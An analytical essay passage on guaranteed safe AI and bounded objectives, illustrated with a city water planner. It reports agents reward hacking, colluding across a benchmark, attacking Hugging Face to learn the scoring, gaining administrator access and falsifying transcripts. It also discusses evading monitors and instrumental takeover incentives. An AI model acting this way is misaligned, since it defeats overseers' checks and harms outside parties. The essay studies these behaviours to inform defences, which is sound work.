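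A large enough gain in delivered water can outweigh a penalty like *MOPO*'s, but no score changes the result of a worst-case check. A sound overapproximation of the whole system extends this worst-case approach to every part of the model, from the farmers to the aquifer.

### Trusting the most cautious credible theory

Somebody still has to decide which possibilities belong in the set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses data to choose them. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm could let the majority outvote the correct member. Using the highest estimate never underestimates the danger, but it lets a single member with an absurd theory block everything, so the method drops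 theories that the evidence has made implausible.

It ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps. If the true theory has prior probability *p* and α is less than *d* × *p*, then with probability at least 1 − *d*, the method never drops the true theory and the bound holds at every moment and for every action.

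The bound matters for premise 3 because it holds for every action. An average error rate stops applying once a planner selects unusual plans, but this bound covers all of them at once, even when the agent's own earlier choices have shaped the data. It requires that the true theory be on the list from the start and that the computer calculate the probabilities correctly.

The paper's experiment shows how much less useful this makes the agent. The agent chooses one of ten levers on each of up to 25 turns. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a certain level, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. Because 1,024 theories are equally likely at the start, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close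 to 1, since the guardrail then rejected few actions. In a separate test of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk of an explosion on each turn. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%.

The method can guard against one kind of deception, tampering with the instruments that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the instruments *record* harm. The two make identical predictions as long as the instruments work, so no amount of data collected in that time can separate them. With a small enough α, however, both are likely to stay on the list until someone first tampers with the instruments. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail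 can block a plan that moves the gauges away from a contaminated well.

Bengio and colleagues leave open what happens when a neural network approximates these calculations, as it would have to for any realistic list of theories. They ask what would stop the agent from learning to exploit weaknesses in the network that estimates the risk. The agent could then exploit the risk estimate much as the Doom controller exploited its learned model of the game.

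### Falling back

Because any list may omit the truth, designers still need a run-time monitor and a backup system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a conservative baseline controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe for the whole year. If the prediction for the step after next lies outside the recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over on the next step.

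This suits pumps and pressures well. It shortens the horizon over which the model has to be right, and the theorem on safe horizons shows how valuable that is. But the verifier still has to predict which states are recoverable. Once the city signs a 30-year contract or farmers drill 200 new wells, no baseline controller can reverse it, so a sound check would have to stop the plan before the city signs. It could do so only if the model included the farmers' response.

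### Is a useful sound model possible in an open domain?

Ammann wrote that defence mainly to answer two critics: Andrew Dickson, in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The relevant objection is that a model can't feasibly be both sound and precise enough to be useful in an open domain, where people and nature can respond in ways nobody has listed. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed but not that the craft would land.

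Ammann replies that a model can leave out most of the detail. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that none lets the virus in, without simulating a human body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, since sound overapproximations typically rule out some acceptable cases. A second example is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. The approximation was useful, but as Ammann acknowledges, it had no certified limit on its error, so it resembles the learned models that planners exploit.

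Dalrymple has a simpler answer to the worry about precision. If a sound bound is too loose to justify confidence in a plan, nobody releases the plan, and the project fails without hurting anyone. This is correct as long as the bound really is sound. The critics' point about imprecision then concerns the project's commercial usefulness rather than its safety.

The critics have a stronger case about soundness itself. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected that a proof of safety in an open world would need a perfect account of what the model leaves out, which he said is impossible. Engineers can come close for the city's pumps, because the manufacturer has tested the equipment to its limits. For a purchase of 40% of the region's water rights, somebody must list every way farmers, courts and rival cities could respond, and no test can show that the list is complete.

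The two problems also interact, because if the verifier rejects every profitable plan for having too wide a range of possible responses, the city will be tempted to narrow the range. A consultant may argue that farmers have never drilled more than 50 wells in a year. The new limit will look reasonable, and the verifier will approve the plan. Dalrymple's harmless failure therefore depends on people accepting "no plan" as an answer, year after year, while the planner keeps proposing ways to get more water.

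## Do today's AI agents reach for loopholes and resources?

The agents trained in learned simulators had nothing to acquire and nobody to persuade. By contrast, AI agents built on language models run commands, search the web and pursue a task for hours, often on networks that contain passwords, other people's computers and other agents.

*Reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, is easy to confuse with gaining influence, which means getting resources or access that would help with many tasks. Suppose an agent has to bring down the lead readings at a city's taps. It is reward hacking if it runs each tap for ten minutes before taking the sample, and gaining influence if it obtains the password to the regional control system. Reward hacking alone shows that a system can find weak points in a check, while stealing a password shows only that it seeks access. The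 full argument concerns cases where the two occur together, such as when the agent uses the password to change the readings.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker measures reward hacking in 20 models as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it interferes with the scoring, meets a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

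OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5) but small compared with the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

These percentages don't measure how often agents sought influence. An agent that crosses a boundary may not gain useful access, and the deleted file is more like the dry village wells, a harm to somebody the objective left out. Some of the most capable models cheated least, which is evidence against the view that better optimisers always cheat more.

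Still, a planner that searches by score keeps the best of many attempts. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 55%. If cheating raises the score and passes the check, the search will select that attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs cybersecurity tests in which models have to find a hidden piece of data called a flag. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the institute counted as cheating any shortcut that the rules banned or that went outside the task's scope. Over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that common tactics included looking up solutions online and attacking systems outside the test,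 such as the one hosting the model. Both count as cheating, although control of the host would help with almost any task and looking up a solution helps with only one.

AISI attributes the behaviour largely to how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just to its capability. It also found that asking models about their conduct was unreliable. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, perhaps partly because they had misunderstood the rules.

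Stricter instructions reduce cheating, but they can also redirect it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. This resembles a switch to the nearest unblocked strategy, and the new strategy brought agents closer to access they could use elsewhere.

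Rejecting a cheat doesn't necessarily get rid of it either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. If a city used a team of AI planners, a rejected plan could therefore become a template for the next one. A sound verifier would reject an exact copy, but a variation might get through a gap that the original missed.

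### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents combined reward hacking with gaining influence on a large scale while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two people from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

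The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the evaluation was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flags anyway, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack by just submitting the flags.

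Along the way, the agents gained working login details, better internet access and eventually administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems, all of which would help with a wide range of tasks. Agents with different tasks worked together on general-purpose cheats because such cheats would help all of them. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, which is that agents with many different goals will seek the same means.

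Some of the behaviour fits the thesis less well. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but said they joined because the research would be broadly useful and they wanted to help their peers. Some even risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would take that risk only if it had little to lose. Many of the volunteers did have little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that were running out of budget or already expected disqualification.

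The incident also reverses the order of events in the argument about verifiers, where a planner seeks influence and runs into flaws in the check by accident. These agents set out to find flaws in the check and gained influence to do so. This order is more dangerous because the 10% ceiling in the forty-fold example depends on the planner being unable to tell which influential plans hide a harm, and agents that study the scorer are trying to find out which ones do.

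The incident also gives premise 2 some support. OpenAI's assumption that the agents were isolated worked like a world model, and it was wrong. The more access the agents gained, the further they moved from the conditions the test's designers had planned for.

The frequency of such behaviour is much harder to estimate. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, though many of the others may never have found the message board. The impossible tasks that provoked the behaviour are also unusual. And METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

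### Other incidents

Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during the British institute's own tests. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described unauthorised actions online and signs of deception.

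These attacks are better evidence that an agent will go beyond its task than that it will exploit a scoring flaw. They would count as gaining influence only if they left the agent with access it could use again.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in ordinary use. An AI classifier labelled 6.6% as unauthorised access and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people post about surprising failures more readily than about uneventful work. A complaint can have several labels, but these percentages don't show how many complaints had both.

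### What training rewards

One explanation for reward hacking is that training teaches it. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

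Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more the copies' behaviour differs, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

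They applied this test to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also grew on average during training. When the documents described a conflict between two parties, neither of them a grader, the difference changed little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient in general. The trend varied in strength across tests, and the results come from unreleased versions of one model.

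Højmark and colleagues expect more of this as developers expand reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments. Tasks with different scoring rules therefore reinforce the same strategy. This resembles instrumental convergence, in which agents with different goals all seek something widely useful, such as money.

More varied training tasks strengthen the effect. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 tasks. A trick that works on only one task can earn reward in 1,000 of them. With 100 tasks, the same trick can earn reward in only 100 attempts, but a strategy that works everywhere can still earn it in all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes such pressures in a mathematical framework developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, for a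 fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

The Price equation, used earlier to describe selection among plans, also applies to training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less active, though the size of the change varied. Because the equation depends on covariance, a feature can spread if it accompanies success, even if it doesn't cause it.

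A city would find a learned habit harder to predict than an incentive in the score. If extra water rights have a shadow price of zero, the score gives the planner no reason to buy them, but it might still do so if buying spare capacity had helped in most of its training tasks.

However, the analogy supports only the part of the argument about exploiting checks. Training reinforces a strategy only if it earns reward. Judging what a grader wants can help with any graded task, but acquiring money or access helps only in tasks where they are useful. A model trained on self-contained mathematics problems may never encounter such a task.

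### A test that found a decline

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) provides evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental behaviour. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a fixed rule to check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program against tests. The paper studies OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from many stages of training.

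They gave 16 of these versions the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, read each answer and scored it from 0 to 1 for signs of the relevant behaviour. Answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

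| Stage of training | Instrumental answers, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate peaked early in RLVR and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, which was tested only before and after RLVR, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Statistical tests support both declines, and the tone of the prompts doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The judging is a weaker point, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. The two agreed on 88% of answers from the final version, so the final rate is more trustworthy than the peak rate.

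Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a verifier for mathematics or code gives a model little reason to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive. This fits the point about what training rewards, and it counts against the view that every kind of reinforcement learning produces power-seeking. It does not contradict the o3 results, because a model can become more sensitive to its grader while writing fewer answers about evading shutdown.

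The study measures what a model writes about a scenario, not how it acts in one. None of its six categories specifically covers acquiring resources. As Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have become less likely to express such reasoning without losing the tendency behind it. They also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reasoned for longer before choosing an action, the judge would have seen less of the actions they planned.

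Direct measurements of resource-seeking come mostly from much simpler systems. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reviews the existing proofs and measurements of power-seeking, which consist of theorems about optimal policies, a theoretical analysis of learned goals, and experiments in small grid worlds. Clark argues that an agent with settled goals has an incentive to weaken human oversight, but leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Clark also grants that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size. So premise 1 is weaker as a claim about today's models than the evidence of cheating might suggest.

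### Facing a formal verifier

These agents faced automated tests, written rules and barriers around their computers, not a formal world model. A proof is much harder to fake, because a falsified transcript can't make an invalid step valid. Gray Swan's percentages therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which planners would get harmful plans past a verifier. To do that, a planner would need an error in the model or a loophole in the specification. The experiments with learned simulators show that a search can find model errors even when it isn't designed to find them.

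The July incident exposes a different problem. A verifier checks what a plan would do once someone carries it out, but the agents at OpenAI did their damage while they were still working on their answers. If the city's planner can reach the internet while it searches for a plan, it can act before it proposes one. The city would have to isolate the planner or apply a specification to the search itself. Either way, the guarantee would depend on another model, this time of the planner's own computers, and that model could be wrong, as OpenAI's assumption of isolation was.

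The verifier's inputs also need protection. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In the cases it saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. A run-time monitor is also automated, and a planner that could alter gauge readings could hide a model error from it or corrupt the data that the city uses to update its world model.

Impossible tasks may be the closest parallel to guaranteed safe AI. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with no legitimate way to succeed. A very cautious verifier could put a planner in the same position, since a verifier that uses a sound overapproximation of the water market might reject every plan that meets the city's demand. A planner that earns credit only for plans that pass would then gain nothing from honest work but could gain a lot by finding an error in the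 model. Giving full credit for correctly reporting that no acceptable plan exists would remove much of that incentive, although the city would need a way to check the report.

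## Do capped scores and deadlines remove the incentive to gain influence?

A planner that gets full credit for correctly reporting that no acceptable plan exists has less to gain from cheating. Bounded objectives extend this idea to tasks the planner can do, by making ordinary success worth as much as anything beyond it. The version in Dalrymple's 2023 list of safety problems has four main parts:

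- The score has both a highest and a lowest possible value, or is simply a yes or a no.
- It covers the whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens and everything the system does along the way, and not only the final state.
- The planner earns nothing for raising its probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98%.
- A timer shuts the system down after a fixed period.

None of this requires a weak AI system. Dalrymple wants to contain a powerful system and limit what people use it for.

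To relieve optimisation pressure, Dalrymple and colleagues already require a safety specification that a plan can satisfy completely. They add that a limit makes complete satisfaction conceivable but does not guarantee that any real plan can achieve it. A city could also meet this requirement and still create optimisation pressure by ranking the passing plans by litres sold. Dalrymple's list removes that pressure by limiting the score as well.

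### Three objectives for the water planner

Suppose two water plans pass the verifier. The ordinary plan uses the city's own network and keeps every district supplied with clean water all year with a probability of 98.4%. The other plan first gains control of the region's water suppliers and succeeds with a probability of 99.7%. It also gives the city more water to sell. The planner's choice depends on the objective:

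| Objective | Ordinary plan | Plan that controls suppliers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded: points for water delivered, minus costs | 100 | 130 | Control suppliers |
| Yes or no: 1 for a full year of clean water, otherwise 0 | 0.984 | 0.997 | Control suppliers |
| Capped: probability of success, counted up to 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | No preference |

The unbounded objective rewards control because the city can sell the extra water, and a still larger takeover might score higher again.

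The yes-or-no objective has a maximum, but the planner can only choose between probabilities of success, and 99.7% is better than 98.4%. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, illustrates this with a magic broom that has to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected score than a 99.9% chance. The broom therefore has a reason to use any spare resources to increase that chance.

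Capping the amount of water would not solve the problem either. If the planner can earn at most 100 points for water, and a year with a failure earns 60, the ordinary plan is worth 99.36 points on average and the takeover 99.88, so the planner still prefers the takeover. Dalrymple's cap instead applies to the probability of avoiding a failure. Both plans exceed the 98% cap, so the takeover's extra 1.3 percentage points earn nothing, and more influence would not raise the planner's score.

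The lower limit on the score matters because, without it, rare disasters can dominate a planner's average score. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million points in a disaster would lower that average by 10 points. The planner might then build up large reserves to guard against something that will almost certainly never happen.

Scoring whole trajectories can rule out some ways of reaching the right final state. If only the state of the taps and reservoirs on 31 December counted, the planner could cut off two districts in November to refill the reservoirs. A score for the whole year can deny credit for this. It can also deny credit for particular actions, such as threatening a supplier, but only if somebody thought to include them.

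### Influence has to pay off before the deadline

Influence usually takes time to acquire. Suppose the planner spends *a* days gaining it and earns *c* fewer points on each of those days because it is neglecting its ordinary work. From then until the deadline on day *T*, the influence brings in *g* extra points a day. Gaining influence is worthwhile only if

g × (T − a) > c × a, or equivalently T > a × (1 + c/g).

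Suppose a planner needs 120 days to take control of the suppliers, losing 2 points a day during that time and gaining 1 extra point a day afterwards. The takeover raises its total score only if the deadline is more than 360 days away. Over a full year, the planner loses 240 points and gains 245, so the takeover is barely worthwhile. With a deadline of 182 days, it would gain only 62 points for the same loss.

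Grace (2022) similarly argues, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that maximising a goal gives an AI system a reason to alter the universe drastically only if the goal puts enough weight on the distant future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. The argument is persuasive about the universe, but less so about a regional water market, which a planner might take over within months.

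The protection also weakens as planners get faster. If the planner can gain control of the suppliers in 12 days instead of 120, the takeover raises its score under any deadline more than 36 days away. With the 182-day deadline, it would gain 170 points and lose 24.

Some delays don't depend on the planner's speed. If the law requires 20 days' notice before water rights change hands, *a* can't fall below 20, and a deadline of 60 days or less removes the incentive however fast the planner is. But this protects the city only against influence that requires a legal transfer. A planner could get a password or buy a financial contract within minutes.

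The cost *c* may shrink too. An AI system that can run many copies of itself doesn't have to neglect the pumps while it negotiates. If *c* is zero, the condition reduces to T > a, and any influence that arrives before the deadline is worth having. The same is true of a yes-or-no score if gaining influence doesn't reduce the chance of success in the meantime. (The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a single flag to find and a limited budget, and they still gained administrator rights along the way.)

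### From a deadline to a shutdown timer

If the score stops counting after a year, the planner has no reason to either continue or stop at that point. A shutdown timer gives it a reason to stop. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie explain how this could work in Dalrymple's scheme. The reward turns negative after the time limit unless the system has shut down gracefully. In their example, a high-level policy might run for a week, while the narrow systems that carry out its tasks run for about a minute. People can then restart everything if the results are unsatisfactory.

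Few takeovers of a water market could produce a net gain within a week. But Kolly and Segerie hypothesise, rather than show, that training can produce behaviour with such a time limit, and they suggest experiments to test this.

A reward for shutting down can create the same problem as a yes-or-no goal. If the planner gains by raising the probability of its shutdown from 99.9% to 99.99%, it has a reason to seek control over the machines that switch it off, or to leave another system behind to check that it has shut down. The shutdown reward therefore needs its own cap.

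Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) study another way to keep agents from resisting shutdown in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. They train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A water planner trained this way could prefer one 12-month plan to another, but it would have no preference between running for 12 months and running for 18, so it would have no reason to buy influence to stay switched on. It might still buy influence to get a better result within the 12 months.

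### Training with a short horizon

So far the planner has been a search procedure that ranks plans by a written score. If the planner is instead a trained model, its behaviour depends on what training rewarded. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If buying water rights in January tends to raise the score in December, training reinforces the purchase even if nobody understands why it helps.

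Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In its basic form, training gives each action credit only for

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. Planning for the future therefore has to come from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. Benefits that arrive after the current step therefore don't count towards the payback condition.

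They tested the method in three settings where an early action can make cheating possible later:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Nationality didn't affect the decisions of the model trained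 with MONA.
- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. By first pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent could score twice.

The agent's behaviour in the grid world comes closest to gaining influence, because it works to disable a safeguard first and benefits later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also found that optimising more steps ahead made the agent more likely to block the camera, as the payback condition predicts.

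The quality and source of approval matter a great deal. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, using the decision a frozen model made from the summary. The hidden hints about nationality came back. Heath replaced the grid world's perfect overseer with a trained one. In the best version, the agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

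A city could apply MONA by having engineers judge each month's proposals before anyone knows the results. But the engineers might reward influence themselves. If they think extra water rights will be useful next summer, they will approve the purchase, and training will reinforce it. Although MONA discourages long schemes that nobody understands, the engineers could still approve an ordinary-looking purchase that happens to drain the village wells.

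The method also doesn't prevent harm within a single step, such as signing a contract for 40% of the region's water rights. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step safely below the smallest size that could do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that this may severely restrict strongly superhuman systems. The method also reduces performance, because agents won't learn excellent strategies whose value no overseer can recognize. For that reason, and because the risks at the time were limited, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

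### An agent that never stops checking

Nick Bostrom raised a well-known objection to finite goals. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes an agent whose only goal is to have ten paperclips. Even when the tenth seems to be finished, the agent always does better by checking the count again than by stopping. A water planner could similarly keep buying sensors, laboratories and computing power to make sure no district had gone dry.

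This is the same problem that yes-or-no goals have, and the cap on probability solves it. Once the planner is 98% sure of success, adding another sensor doesn't raise its score. A deadline also helps, because checking is useful only while there is time to correct a shortfall. If the goal is to make ten paperclips "as soon as possible", there is no time after which checking becomes useless.

The planner's internal routines must be capped too. Soares defines a "task" as a goal bounded in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled and the effort needed to fulfil it, and wants the system's internal optimisation routines to be tasks as well. Suppose the water planner has a routine that forecasts demand as accurately as possible. That routine could always benefit from more data and computing power, even after the overall plan had reached its cap.

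### A cap above what ordinary plans can reach

If the city sets the cap at 99%, the ordinary plan scores 0.984 and the takeover scores 0.99. The planner chooses the takeover, just as it did with the yes-or-no objective. A city might well want 99%, since an annual success rate of 98% means a failure about once every 50 years. Before choosing a cap, the city should ask its engineers for several ordinary plans and use the world model to estimate how often each plan would succeed.

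Shorter deadlines make the cap harder to set. Suppose the city splits the year into 12 monthly tasks and treats their failures as independent. A cap of 98% a month would guarantee only a 78% chance of getting through the year. To keep the annual figure at 98%, the monthly cap has to be 99.83%. The ordinary plan's 98.4% for the year corresponds to 99.87% a month, which still reaches the cap, but the margin shrinks from 0.4 percentage points to less than 0.04.

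The incentive can also return partway through a task. Suppose the ordinary plan has a 99.8% chance of success in a normal year and a 72% chance in a drought, and droughts come in one year out of 20. Its overall chance of success is 98.4%, so in January it reaches the cap of 98%. If a drought begins in April and the planner then makes a new plan, the ordinary plan's chance of success is only 72%. Gaining influence that improves the chance of success now raises the planner's score, until that chance is back at 98%.

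The city could avoid this by choosing a complete policy in January, including what to do in a drought, and not letting the planner optimise again. But this conflicts with the advice to approve plans for short periods and revise them when observations contradict the model. As a compromise, the city could lower the cap when conditions worsen, so that the planner gets full credit for doing about as well as an ordinary plan could.

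### When the planner misjudges its chances

The cap applies to the planner's *estimate* of its probability of success. If the planner estimates that the ordinary plan has a 97.5% chance of success, it will choose to control the suppliers, even if the real figure is above the cap. If it estimates 98.4% and the truth is 90%, the city gets a less reliable supply than it expected, but the planner has no extra reason to gain influence. With monthly tasks, the margin is less than 0.04 percentage points, so even a tiny underestimate restores the incentive.

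Cautious world models make underestimates more likely. A verifier that uses worst-case assumptions about farmers, prices and rainfall might guarantee only a 93% chance of success for the ordinary plan. Owning more reservoirs would raise that guarantee, because the water is there whatever the farmers do, but persuading the farmers would not, because a worst-case model doesn't assume that persuasion works. Caution could therefore restore the incentive to gain some kinds of influence. The obvious remedy is to set the cap using the same cautious estimates, for example at 92%, instead of comparing a worst-case figure with a target meant for a best estimate.

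### A trained system with a different goal

Suppose developers use the capped score to train a planner on thousands of simulated cities. A model that learns to reach 98% and then stop gets the full score, but so does one that learns to push the probability as high as it can, because the capped score is the same at 98% and at 99.7%. Training gives developers no way to tell the two apart, and only the first has the bounded goal they intended. Which one they get may depend on tendencies the model had already learned elsewhere.

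Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that although MONA removes the reward for cheating over several steps, a model that developers have given a "character" may still pursue strategies that this training did not encourage. Grace thinks it is unclear whether training systems on fairly short-term goals would naturally give them very long-term ones.

A conventional search program that ranks plans by the written score avoids part of this problem, because its objective is the score the city wrote. But if a trained model generates the candidate plans, the program can only choose among those, and a model with a strong tendency to acquire resources might generate only plans that do so.

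### What happens to the four-step argument

If the cap works, premise 1 is false for the capped task, because influence adds nothing to the score of a plan that already reaches 98%. This also weakens premise 3, because the search no longer favours influential plans over ordinary ones that reach the cap.

In the forty-fold example, 1% of plans were influential, the check was wrong about 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest, and searching for high scores raised the error rate from 0.2% to 8%. If the planner instead chooses at random from all the plans that reach a cap, the error rate depends on how high the cap is. If 90% of influential plans and 60% of the others reach it, influential plans make up about 1.5% of the candidates, and the error rate is about 0.25%. If the cap is so high that only 2% of the others reach it, while 90% of influential plans still do, the influential share rises to 31%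 and the error rate to about 3.2%. If only influential plans can reach the cap, the error rate is 10%, which is worse than in the original search.

The cap has less effect on errors unrelated to influence. A plan can still reach 98% because the world model overestimates its chance of success, but the planner gains nothing by searching for plans that the model overestimates even more.

The cap doesn't affect premise 2. The plan to control the suppliers still depends on how farmers, courts and rival cities respond, and the world model predicts those responses no better than before. The cap removes the reward for choosing this plan but doesn't forbid it, so a planner with no preference between the two plans could still propose controlling the suppliers.

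## What decides between plans that all reach the cap?

When several plans reach the cap, the choice between them depends on something other than the score, perhaps a random draw, a habit from training or the order in which the search tries plans.

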